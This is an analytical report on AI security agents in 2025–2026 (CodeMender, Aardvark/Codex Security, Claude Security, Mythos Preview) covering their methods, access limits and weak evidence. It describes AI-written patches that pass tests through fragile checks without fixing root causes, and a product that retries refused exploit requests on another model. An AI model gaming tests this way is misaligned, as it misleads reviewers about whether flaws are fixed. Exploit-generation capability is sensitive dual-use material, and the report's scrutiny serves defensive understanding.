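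The argument became public that autumn over a bug in the code for LucasArts Smush, a video format used in the 1995 game *Rebel Assault II*. FFmpeg's developers fixed the bug but called such reports "CVE slop", according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*. They asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar companies to run AI on "people's hobby code" and then expect volunteers to fix the bugs. They argued that if Google could pay to find bugs, it could also send patches or money.

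Google's defenders replied that the flaw existed whether or not Google reported it, and that attackers with similar AI would soon find it too. PiunikaWeb (2025) also reports the view that such a widely used project has to take responsibility for its security, even if volunteers maintain it. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard argued that publishing vulnerabilities serves the public even when it burdens maintainers, as Jacobs reports in *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*.

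Google's defenders have the better case on the bug itself. "Slop" suggests a false report, but the bug was real. The game's age doesn't make the bug harmless, because an attacker can send a file in any format that the victim's copy of FFmpeg will open, and at least some standard copies support the game's format.

FFmpeg's complaint about who should write or fund the fixes is much harder to answer. Google uses FFmpeg in its own products and employs engineers who could write them. A maintainer would still have had to review each patch, but Google would have done much of the work. Deadlines can also drive maintainers away. Nick Wellnhofer, the unpaid maintainer of the widely used library libxml2, spent hours sorting through security reports and described Project Zero as "breathing down the necks of volunteers". He decided to give up the role. Losing such people is also a security problem. The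 backdoor found in the compression library XZ Utils in 2024 was planted by an attacker whom an overworked volunteer had accepted as a fellow maintainer.

Google has since moved closer to FFmpeg's position. It introduced CodeMender in October 2025 to write patches as well as find flaws. In March 2026 it joined Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in pledging a combined $12.5 million to open-source security, partly to help maintainers turn what Kotsovinos and Flynn called "a flood of AI-generated findings" into fixes. The sum is small for companies of their size, and the backlog of unpatched findings grew considerably that year.

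## CodeMender, from reviewed patches to public preview, 2025 to 2026

Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an agent that writes patches, on 6 October 2025, the same autumn as the dispute with FFmpeg. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) gave a related reason for building it: as agents such as Big Sleep find more flaws, people will struggle to fix them all by hand. At first, Google ran CodeMender itself, and outsiders saw only the patches. From late July 2026, Google Cloud customers could run it on their own code.

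### How CodeMender writes a patch

CodeMender starts by looking for the root cause of a crash, because a crash report shows where the program failed, which may be far from the mistake that caused the failure. A check added at the point of the crash may stop that one crash but leave the mistake for another input to trigger. To find the cause, CodeMender uses Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons longer before answering, with a debugger and a code browser much like Big Sleep's.

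The model can also use older methods of program analysis. Static analysis examines code without running it, for example to trace how a number in a file reaches a function. Dynamic analysis watches the program as it runs, and fuzzing feeds it strange inputs. An SMT solver determines whether any values could satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. The agent could use one to find out whether any length would pass a program's size check and still be too big for the buffer.

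In one of Google's examples, the crash report showed a heap buffer overflow, an overflow in the region of memory used for data whose size is known only while the program runs. The program was reading XML, a text format made of nested, labelled elements. Software that reads XML usually tracks which elements are still open with a stack, a list that grows when an element opens and shrinks when it closes. After studying the debugger's output and searching the code, the agent concluded that the program was mismanaging this stack, which caused the overflow elsewhere. An extra length check where the overflow occurred would probably have stopped the crash without fixing the stack. CodeMender's patch changed only a few lines, and most of the work was finding which lines to change.

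In a second example, the flaw involved an object's lifetime, the period during which a program may safely use a piece of memory. To fix it, the agent had to modify the project's custom system for generating C code. Popa and Flynn do not name the project in either example.

After writing a patch, CodeMender checks it for errors. Differential testing runs the old and new versions of the code on the same inputs and compares their behavior. A second model, the critic, compares the original and changed code to look for regressions, meaning things that worked before the change and no longer do. If it finds one, the agent revises the patch. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) compares these critics to peer reviewers and describes them as also checking a patch's security and whether it follows the project's coding standards. In 2025, a human researcher reviewed every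 patch that passed these checks before Google submitted it.

That last step was sensible, because patches by AI models can pass tests without removing the vulnerability. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, describe a 2026 experiment at the password-manager company 1Password. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six complicated, high-impact vulnerabilities. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's other behavior. Both models had low success rates across the scenarios, some of which let them revise their work using an automatic validator. They often blocked some ways to exploit the flaw but missed others, or added fragile checks that satisfied the tests without fixing the root cause.

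Mierczuk and colleagues found the type of bad patch that CodeMender's root-cause analysis is supposed to prevent, and a critic model could well miss the flaw for the same reasons as the model that wrote the patch. However, they did not test CodeMender, and they picked hard cases, so their results don't show how often it fails.

### Rewriting libwebp before anyone finds the bug

Google also used CodeMender to rewrite code with no known flaws. The main example is libwebp, a widely used image compression library written in C. A C program usually refers to a block of memory by its starting address alone. The address does not include the block's length, so the program can read or write past the end without detecting the error.

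CodeMender added bounds-safety annotations to parts of libwebp. Each annotation specifies how much memory an address covers, for example by naming a neighboring variable that holds the number of items in the block. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, then inserts a check before the program uses the block. The program stops if an access would fall outside the limits.

Doing this to old code is slow, because a change in one place can cause errors in others. In Google's demonstration, the agent starts from a compiler error about an address called "bit_depths" and works out the right annotation. In another case, its annotations stop the code from compiling, and it fixes them. In a third, a judge model detects that the agent's change has altered how a function behaves, and the agent corrects it.

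Google chose libwebp because of CVE-2023-4863, a heap buffer overflow that attackers had used as part of a "zero-click" exploit against iPhones, which requires no action from the victim. Popa and Flynn argue that the annotations would have made this flaw, and most other buffer overflows in the annotated parts, "unexploitable forever". They don't describe testing this by restoring the old bug and attacking the annotated version, but the claim follows fairly directly from how the checks work. The checks stop an out-of-bounds write however the attacker triggers it, so defenders don't need to know the bug exists.

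"Unexploitable" is a little too strong. An attacker could still send an image that makes the program stop, which is a nuisance on a phone and could be worse on a server. The protection also depends on people building libwebp with a compiler that supports the annotations and with the checks turned on. It doesn't address other kinds of flaws, such as a missing permission check. Still, it removes a whole class of serious attacks from the annotated code, which a patch for a single bug can't do.

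### Seventy-two accepted fixes, out of how many?

By the time of the announcement, Google had been building CodeMender for six months, and open-source projects had accepted 72 security fixes from the agent into their official code. Some of these projects had as many as 4.5 million lines. This is good evidence that the agent can write patches that maintainers will accept, including in very large programs.

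Popa and Flynn's account is weaker evidence of the agent's reliability. They write that maintainers had accepted "many" of the patches, but they don't say how many Google submitted, how many the maintainers rejected, or how many Google's own reviewers discarded beforehand. They also don't separate repairs of specific vulnerabilities from preventive rewrites like the one in libwebp.

Maintainers could have rejected many of CodeMender's fixes. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) found that 46.41% of the fixes proposed to software projects by four other coding agents (Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude) were rejected. At that rate, 72 accepted fixes would mean about 134 submitted and 62 rejected. CodeMender's rejection rate was probably lower, since Google's researchers had filtered its patches. In that case, the more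 useful figure is how many patches the researchers discarded, because a customer who runs the agent alone will have to do that filtering.

Popa and Flynn planned to publish technical papers and reports "in the coming months". In May 2026, Chris Steffen of the research firm Enterprise Management Associates told CSO Online in *Google folds CodeMender into agent ecosystem amid push for AI-led AppSec* (2026) that there was still no published data on false positives, regressions or the accuracy of fixes in companies' private code. Steffen expected Google to release some because large customers would ask for it. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted in July that this data was still missing and that Google had not published patch-acceptance rates either. Google does not seem to have published this data since.

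### From maintainers to invited experts

The first outsiders to benefit were maintainers who received finished patches. Google planned to gradually approach more maintainers of critical open-source projects, learn from their feedback, and eventually release CodeMender to all software developers. Popa and Flynn said they were "taking a cautious approach, focusing on reliability", and did not mention misuse as a reason. Reliability was a reasonable explanation for an early research project, because a faulty patch can break a program or hide a vulnerability that everyone then believes is gone.

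Google widened access to CodeMender on 19 May 2026 at its annual I/O developer conference. *Google wants to compete with Anthropic’s Mythos* (Field, 2026), an article in The Verge, reports that the company was inviting select groups of experts to test the agent's API. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, said that Google was already talking to governments and companies about using CodeMender to audit their systems. Google does not appear to have named the experts or explained how it chose them.

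By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Google's executives discussed CodeMender partly as a response. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, credited Anthropic with showing how useful the largest models are for this work, and told reporters that it was "something we are capable of doing as well." Kavukcuoglu argued in Arab News' *Google doubles down on ‘AI for all’* (2026) that security will matter more as agents write more of the world's code.

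Google also said at I/O that CodeMender would soon join its Agent Platform, the Google Cloud service for building and running AI agents. Steffen called this "very likely a strategy pivot" and thought Google had concluded that large companies would trust a tool to repair their code only if it ran inside a system that already controls and records what agents do.

### The public preview of July 2026

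The preview opened on 21 July 2026. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) describes a product that does more than the 2025 agent. A customer can ask CodeMender to scan code for vulnerabilities or give it a list from another security scanner. CodeMender then tries to verify each finding by building the program, writing an exploit and running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the customer's own machines. If the exploit works, the flaw is real and worth fixing first. CodeMender then writes and tests a patch, which a developer must approve.

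Reports differ on who could join the preview. TechRepublic wrote that it was for selected enterprise customers, and only for testing. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* describe a public preview for Agent Platform customers. Google Cloud's later setup instructions, *Install and configure the CLI*, fit the second account better because they require only a cloud project with two services switched on and an ordinary user permission, and mention no application or vetting. The limit to testing may still have applied to everyone, since previews commonly have that condition.

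An agent that builds unfamiliar code and runs exploits could damage the computer it works on, so the default settings are strict. CodeMender normally asks before it runs a command or changes a file. The sandbox has no network connection, and it hides the folders where developers usually keep keys and passwords. A project can include its own CodeMender settings, but these can only tighten the protections, so a malicious project's settings cannot switch them off.

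Verification also puts ordinary customers at a disadvantage, because a public model's safeguards may block requests to write an exploit. By November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, the standard versions of Gemini 4 could refuse such requests. When that happens, CodeMender retries with a restricted cyber model if the customer has been approved for one, and otherwise with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the default model. A customer who chose Gemini 4 but has no special access may therefore get the weaker default model for the hardest part of the job.

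Google's launch post included comments from three early customers. Scott Ponte, head of security operations at the brokerage Robinhood, made the most specific claim, that CodeMender "consistently identified critical vulnerabilities that our other AI-enabled tools completely missed". Iain Mulholland of Salesforce said it shortened the path from a confirmed vulnerability to a tested fix. Ashwin Kannan of the security company Palo Alto Networks called it fast, comprehensive and "genuinely ambitious". The comments are poor evidence because, as is normal in a vendor's announcement, none gave a number, named the other tools or mentioned a fault. Google's Chrome and YouTube teams were also using the agent.

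### What Google keeps of a customer's code

CodeMender's reasoning runs on Google's servers, while a small program on the customer's computer reads the files, builds the code and runs the exploits. This program sends Google excerpts or the contents of particular files, along with vulnerability details, proposed patches and command results, but it does not upload the whole codebase.

Google keeps each session's data, including pieces of code, for up to seven days so that customers can resume an interrupted scan, though they can delete it sooner. Google promises that its engineers cannot read customers' data in the live system, even to investigate errors, and that it does not train models on customers' code. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* adds that the stored session data is encrypted and that the promise about training also covers customers' prompts and security findings.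 Google Cloud had set the same seven-day limit in August, near the start of the preview.

Gerstenhaber and Viernickel advertised "zero retention of source code data", which is hard to reconcile with a seven-day retention limit. A week hardly matters for most code, but session data could include a description of a serious unfixed flaw alongside the code that contains it. Customers with something sensitive to protect would do well to delete session data as soon as the scan ends.

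### Patches through OSS-Fuzz

On 29 July, eight days after the preview opened, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that open-source maintainers had a different route to CodeMender through OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. When OSS-Fuzz finds a vulnerability, it sends the crash details and relevant code to CodeMender, which explores several possible causes in parallel and writes a patch. The system then checks in an isolated environment that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes on the original input and still passes its functional tests. A Google engineer reviews the result, and the maintainer receives the patch with the bug report.

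The service covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, which is a good place to start because the agent doesn't have to decide whether the bug is real. Kilian and Ingram put fuzzing's false positive rate near zero, while AI scanners often report bugs that don't exist. They also say that most projects could not afford to have a frontier model scan a large codebase continuously.

Projects enrolled in OSS-Fuzz receive patches unless they opt out. Google also checks each project's rules on AI-written code and sends nothing if the project restricts it. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that such rules exist because many maintainers have received large numbers of AI-generated patches that weren't worth the time it took to review them.

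This partly meets the request for patches from FFmpeg's developers. But it doesn't help with the flaws that AI agents find by reading code, which are now arriving fastest. Google does not seem to have published how many patches it has sent through OSS-Fuzz or how many projects accepted them, and no maintainer appears to have published a detailed assessment.

### What changed between October and July

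Google limited CodeMender in 2025 because it wasn't yet sure of the patches. It has since opened the agent more widely, but the only public evidence it has offered that the patches have become reliable is customers' comments and its own use of the tool. It may have stronger evidence internally. Google Cloud acknowledges in its documentation that it doesn't publish formal evaluations for each programming language.

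The clearest change is in who reviews CodeMender's patches. In 2025 Google's researchers reviewed every patch, because a bad one would have gone to a volunteer. In the preview, the customer's own developers review the patches and decide whether to accept them, so Google could open the agent without first making it much more reliable. Google's engineers still review patches in the OSS-Fuzz programme, where the recipients are again maintainers. Kilian and Ingram call this temporary, but it suggests that nine months after the announcement Google was not ready to send out unreviewed patches.

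Demand had also changed. Clemens Viernickel, the Google Cloud product director responsible for the launch, told The Stack, in *Google joins AI vulnerability fight with code fixing agent*, that models like Mythos were finding and exploiting flaws so quickly that companies needed agents to write patches at the same pace. On a call with analysts, he said that discovering a vulnerability takes minutes to days, while developing, testing and approving a patch takes 20 to 70 days. CodeMender can shorten development and testing but can't do much about approval. If developers are already short of time, producing patches faster may just lengthen the queue for approval.

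Money is a likely reason too. Field reported that AI companies had begun to see security as an important source of revenue, and Google intends to charge for CodeMender after the preview, based on how much text the models process. This is compatible with Viernickel's explanation, since customers will pay for such a tool only if they have more flaws than they can fix.

On the day Google opened the preview, it still reserved the version of CodeMender that runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners. Infosecurity Magazine attributes this restriction to the model's dual-use abilities, a concern that Popa and Flynn had not raised about the agent in 2025.

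## OpenAI's Aardvark private beta, October 2025 to March 2026

OpenAI announced Aardvark in October 2025, the same month that Google DeepMind announced CodeMender. The agent ran on GPT-5, OpenAI's general-purpose model, and looked for vulnerabilities in an organisation's code, tested them and proposed patches. OpenAI let a small number of outside organisations connect Aardvark to their own code, so those partners had to judge the findings themselves, whereas Google was still running its agents in-house and sending out the results.

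### From threat model to patch

Aardvark worked on a repository, which stores a program's code and a record of every change to it, called a commit. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes four stages of work, followed by human review.

The agent first read the whole repository and wrote a threat model, which describes what the program has to protect and where an attacker might get in. For an online shop, it might record that anyone on the internet can reach the order page and that customers' orders must stay private. The agent needs this because whether code is dangerous can depend on the program it is in. For example, a function that deletes any file it is told to is harmless in a tool that one developer runs at home but dangerous on a public website.

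When a partner connected a repository, Aardvark scanned the project's history for flaws, then compared each new commit with the rest of the code and the threat model. Suppose a programmer at the shop adds a page that displays an order when given its number, but forgets to check that the order belongs to the customer asking for it. The page works without crashing, so a fuzzer would find nothing wrong. An agent that has already noted that orders are private has a fair chance of spotting the missing check.

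In the third stage, Aardvark tried to trigger the suspected flaw in a sandbox. In the shop example, it could create two customers, log in as one and request the other's order. If the order came back, the flaw was real, and the reviewer had steps to reproduce it. This stage was Aardvark's main protection against false positives, but some flaws appear only in a complete running system with databases and accounts. OpenAI later wrote that the tool tests findings this way "where possible", and that it does better when the customer sets up a test environment for the project.

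Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then wrote a patch. Aardvark scanned the patch and attached it to the finding, and a person decided whether to apply it.

Aardvark read code, wrote tests and ran them, much as a human researcher would, and did not rely on fuzzing. Its initial study of a repository could take up to several days, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Codex Security to help developers fix software vulnerabilities* (2026).

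### Who could join, and on what terms

Organisations applied through OpenAI's *Aardvark Private Beta Interest Form*. OpenAI was "curating a small group" and warned that it could not take everyone. Applicants had to keep their code on GitHub Cloud, the hosted service that Aardvark connected to, and commit to using the agent throughout the beta and giving feedback. Once selected, participants received and signed a beta agreement and a data policy. OpenAI promised not to train its models on the code they shared.

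Open-source projects could apply too, and OpenAI planned to offer free scans to selected non-commercial ones. OpenAI does not seem to have explained how it chose among applicants or published a list of those it admitted.

OpenAI said it was running the private beta of Aardvark "to validate and refine its capabilities in the field". Partners would work with OpenAI staff on detection accuracy, sandbox tests and reports. The terms fit this explanation well. The application form listed no check of who applicants were or whether they owned the code, which a company that mainly feared misuse would have wanted. GPT-5 was also already public, so keeping Aardvark private withheld its harness from attackers but not the underlying model.

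OpenAI was worried about misuse of its models more generally. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025), it reported that its models' scores on capture-the-flag hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. It was planning as though each new model could reach a "High" level of cyber ability, which would include breaking into well-defended systems with new exploits. It responded with a separate trusted access programme, through which it released restricted fine-tuned models such as GPT-5.4-Cyber from April 2026. The same post described Aardvark as a tool for defenders and invited more applications, but did not warn that it could be dangerous.

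### What 92% recall leaves out

OpenAI's main evidence at launch was a test on "golden" repositories, in which Aardvark found 92% of known and deliberately planted vulnerabilities. This recall rate is high, but OpenAI did not give the number of flaws or repositories, or report separate results for known and planted flaws. GPT-5's training data may have included descriptions of some of the known flaws, and planted flaws can be easier to spot than ones that programmers make by accident.

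A more serious gap is that OpenAI published no false-alarm rate, the share of clean commits that the agent wrongly flags. OpenAI also reported that about 1.2% of commits introduce bugs, so a team that runs Aardvark on 10,000 commits would have about 120 faulty ones. With 92% recall, the agent would catch about 110 of them and miss 10. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the 9,880 clean commits (an assumed rate), it would raise 494 false alarms, and only about 18% of the team's 604 alerts would be real.

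With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the team would get 99 false alarms, and about 53% of its alerts would be real. At 0.1%, it would get about 10, and 92% would be real. Recall is the same in all three cases, but the first tool wastes most of its users' time while the third is excellent. Clean commits are so much more common than faulty ones that even a small error rate on them largely determines what share of alerts are real. The real situation could be worse, because the 1.2% covers all bugs, many of which have nothing to do with security.

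Someone also has to check each alert. At half an hour each, 494 false alarms would take one person about six working weeks. Even AI companies run short of reviewers. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic reported more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which its reviewers had checked about 6,000 by hand.

### The open-source findings

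OpenAI also ran Aardvark on open-source projects, and 10 of the vulnerabilities it reported had received CVE numbers by the launch. In March 2026 OpenAI raised the count to 14, "with dual reporting on two", which presumably means someone else also reported those two. Its list of examples has 16 CVE numbers, so those two may be additional to the 14.

These findings are better evidence than the benchmark because outsiders accepted them as real. They also include many logic flaws, which Anthropic's search with Claude Opus 4.6 had left out. Nine of the 16 are not memory errors. One let an attacker bypass two-factor login in GOGS, a program for hosting code. Another left old sessions active after a password change, so an intruder with a stolen session could stay logged in.

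The list includes CVE-2025-15467, the OpenSSL overflow that AISLE reported in December 2025. OpenAI does not say when its agent found the bug, but two companies' systems seem to have found the same flaw in one of the most heavily examined libraries in the world. This supports Anthropic's case for shorter disclosure deadlines.

In June 2025, OpenAI announced in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that it would leave its disclosure timelines "open-ended by default", because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, that would take longer to fix. Under the September version of its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI reports a flaw privately and usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent. A security engineer reviews every automatically generated report before OpenAI sends it. Reports should include steps to reproduce the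 flaw where possible, and OpenAI generally doesn't claim bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports.

OpenAI may publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, if the maintainer can't be reached, or if the maintainer "has not acted with appropriate diligence". It may also publish to protect its own interests or the public's.

Volunteers like FFmpeg's developers would probably prefer OpenAI's open-ended policy to Project Zero's fixed 90 days. But it could bring back the slow fixes that led Project Zero to set a deadline. Maintainers also can't plan around it as they could with a long fixed deadline, because they don't know when OpenAI will decide it has waited long enough.

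### The March figures and Netgear's account

On 6 March 2026, OpenAI renamed Aardvark "Codex Security", built it into Codex and published results from the beta. Over the previous 30 days, the agent had scanned more than 1.2 million commits in partners' repositories and reported 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones.

Together that is fewer than one serious finding per 100 commits. Even if all of them had been wrong, the false-alarm rate for serious findings would have been below 1%, so the 5% in the example above is too high for them. (OpenAI gave no count of medium and low findings, which also take time to read.) OpenAI argued that because critical issues appeared in under 0.1% of commits, the system could find real problems "while minimizing noise to reviewers". A low number of alerts does limit the noise, but most of those alerts could still be wrong. OpenAI didn't report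 how many of the 11,353 findings the partners confirmed.

OpenAI reported that false positive rates had fallen by more than 50% across all repositories, and that the rate of findings with exaggerated severity had fallen by more than 90%. In one case, it said, repeated scans of the same code produced 84% less noise than at the start. OpenAI gave no starting value for any of these reductions. If 80% of findings were false at first, halving the rate would leave 40% false, and reviewers would still waste much of their time. If 10% were false at first, halving the rate would leave 5%, which would satisfy most security teams. The 84% figure also describes a single case, which OpenAI may have picked because it was the best, and OpenAI did not define "noise".

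It is still believable that false positives fell during the beta, since reducing them was its purpose and partners had agreed to give OpenAI the feedback it needed to do so. For example, when a user corrected the severity of a finding, the agent could revise its threat model and judge similar flaws better later.

The only beta partner that OpenAI named in March was Netgear, which makes routers and other network equipment. Netgear said the results "exceeded expectations", the findings were clear and comprehensive, and it often felt as if "an experienced product security researcher was working alongside us". It did not say how many flaws it had fixed or mention any false alarms. OpenAI said that in its own code, Aardvark had found a flaw that let outsiders make its servers send requests on their behalf, and a critical flaw in the authentication that keeps customers' accounts separate. OpenAI's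 security team patched these and many other issues within hours.

### Who could use Codex Security

From 6 March, OpenAI offered Codex Security to ChatGPT Pro, Enterprise, Business and Edu customers, with a month of free use. Pro is a plan for individuals, so people working alone no longer needed OpenAI to select them as partners. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Rolls Out Codex Security Vulnerability Scanner* and reports from other outlets mostly repeated OpenAI's numbers.

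Some open-source maintainers got the agent free through Codex for OSS, a programme that also included ChatGPT accounts and code review. When OpenAI asked maintainers what they needed, they said they already had plenty of vulnerability reports, too many of them poor. OpenAI said that vLLM, a project for running language models, was already using the agent to find and patch flaws as part of its normal work.

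Use grew quickly, and by June OpenAI had scanned more than 30 million commits in over 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the system had automatically judged over 500,000 others to be fixed. The 70,000 figure is more useful because people rarely fix a flaw they think isn't real, while an automatic judgement may only mean that the suspicious code had changed. OpenAI did not give the total number of findings, so neither figure can be used to calculate an accuracy rate.

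OpenAI has kept some control over access. In July it published the code of a command-line version for anyone to read or adapt, but Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* that only approved customers could run scans with it. By autumn OpenAI charged customers of the cloud version for the text its models processed, and still described the product as a research preview on its help page, *Codex Security*. There, OpenAI recommended starting with a few repositories and a dedicated group of reviewers.

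### Anthropic's Claude Code Security

Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) announced a limited preview of a rival product, Claude Code Security, on 20 February, two weeks before OpenAI opened Codex Security. Enterprise and Team customers could apply, and open-source maintainers could ask for free and faster access. SecurityWeek reports that shares in large cybersecurity companies fell sharply after the announcement.

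Like Aardvark, the product read code, followed data through the program and suggested patches for a person to approve. As the two companies described their checks, Aardvark tried to trigger a flaw in a sandbox, while Claude re-examined each of its own findings, tried to prove or disprove it, and gave the user a confidence rating. A successful attack in a sandbox is stronger evidence than a second review by the same model, which may repeat its first mistake, but a second review also works on code that is hard to run.

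Anthropic said it limited access partly because, like OpenAI, it wanted to refine the tool with its users. It also wanted customers to use the tool responsibly, because abilities that help defenders fix flaws "could help attackers exploit them". The second reason is sound in general but doesn't explain much about this product, because Claude Opus 4.6 was already on sale and Carlini's team had needed only standard tools to find flaws with it.

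The preview lasted about ten weeks, compared with just over four months for Aardvark's private beta. On 30 April 2026, Anthropic shortened the tool's name and opened it to all Enterprise customers, now with Claude Opus 4.7 (*Claude Security is now in public beta*, 2026). Hundreds of organisations had tried it by then. They told Anthropic they cared most about findings they could trust and the time from scan to finished fix, and wanted regular scans instead of one-off audits. Suha Can, DoorDash's security chief, said the tool "surfaces deep vulnerabilities accurately". Matt Aromatorio, another head of security, reported closing real vulnerabilities "in minutes, not days". Anthropic published no false positive rate for the preview, so readers can't compare the two products on this most important measure.

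Anthropic said in April that access for its Team and Max plans was "coming soon", but its *Use Claude Security* still listed the beta as Enterprise-only in October. Team customers, who had been able to apply for the preview in February, therefore had less access than an individual with a ChatGPT Pro account.

The October version of Claude Security scans with Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic otherwise gives only to customers it has vetted, but Claude Security users need no vetting, according to *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (Pogorelec, 2026). They receive the model's findings but cannot give it instructions directly. The terms also forbid them to scan code that belongs to others, including open-source projects that are not part of their own software. Without that rule, a customer could use the scanner to find zero-days in somebody else's program.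 The rule depends partly on trust, because anyone can copy open-source code into a private repository.

Nathan Hunstad of the compliance company Vanta told Anthropic that the tool had found "a number of logic flaws that none of our other tools had caught". The findings matched his team's priorities better after the team wrote its own risk policy into the threat model. Anthropic also said that thousands of organisations had used the tool to find more than a million vulnerabilities since April. KIberblick's *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (2026) notes that nobody independent has checked this number, and suggests that customers try the scanner on a repository whose flaws they already know. It would also help to count false alarms as well as hits, and to run the scanner more than once, since two scans of the same code can return different results.

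## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing: who was admitted and why, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to put it on general sale, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only about 50 organisations could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Google and OpenAI had earlier restricted CodeMender and Aardvark to improve them, and the model behind Anthropic's Claude Code Security was already on sale, but this time Anthropic withheld the model itself. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had judged a model too dangerous for the public since OpenAI temporarily held back GPT-2 in 2019.

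### A general-purpose model with one permitted use

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic offered only for defensive security work. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train it to find or exploit flaws, and that those abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

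If that is right, any company that keeps improving its general models will end up with one like Mythos Preview. Anthropic based its case for restricting access on this. Carlini and colleagues expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzing had, but thought attackers might gain more at first. An early start would let defenders fix the most important software before such models became common.

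The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's set of rules for handling dangerous models. A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on Mythos Preview's abilities and risks, states that the policy did not require the company to withhold the model. Anthropic decided case by case, so outsiders had no published threshold for predicting whether it would withhold the next one.

### The evidence at launch

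The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three finds that maintainers had already fixed:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it;
- a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times;
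- several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system on most of the world's servers, which the model combined to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

The ages of these flaws are more impressive than their severity. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the FFmpeg bug critical and think it would be hard to exploit. The OpenBSD bug lets an attacker crash a machine but not get into it, and the Linux attack requires an account on the machine. The low cost of finding such flaws is more worrying. The thousand runs on OpenBSD, which also produced several dozen other findings, cost less than $20,000 in total, an amount many criminal groups could afford.

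On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%, but the two models differed much more at building working exploits, which CyberGym does not test. When Anthropic gave them flaws from an older version of the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 built working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and found a finished one the next morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability was a primary reason for the restricted release.

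The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, not different ways into Firefox. According to the system card, almost every success used the same two flaws, and the test left out the browser's sandbox and other layers of protection. These successes alone would not have let an attacker take over a real user's computer.

Outside testing supported Anthropic's claim of a large advance, within limits. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. In ten attempts at "The Last Ones", the institute's simulated network, the model finished three times and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Nobody was defending that network, so Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared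 the test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. According to the system card, other outside testers found that the model could not discover a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

Anthropic's announcement left out the model's false positive rate. Its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed, but this doesn't show how many of the model's raw findings were wrong. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Lie, 2026) called the announcement "a highlight reel" for this reason. Outsiders could not check most of the findings because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic could not safely describe them. For some flaws, it published a hash, a short code calculated from a document, which will let it prove later that it had the details in April.

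### Fifty organisations and their terms

Anthropic listed 12 launch partners, including itself. The other 11 were Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network-equipment maker Cisco; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement.

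Partners could scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic also expected them to test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure the computers and other devices on their networks, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on a system. Automated monitors checked for misuse, such as attempts to build a computer worm, and for riskier kinds of legitimate work, such as writing exploits, but did not block anything because defenders need to do some of the same things as attackers. Anthropic planned to block worm development and, in most cases, exploit development in public models with strong cyber abilities. Glasswing's safety therefore depended heavily on choosing trustworthy partners.

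Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Split equally among 50 organisations, the full amount would be $2 million each, enough for about 100 searches as large as the one on OpenBSD. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote.

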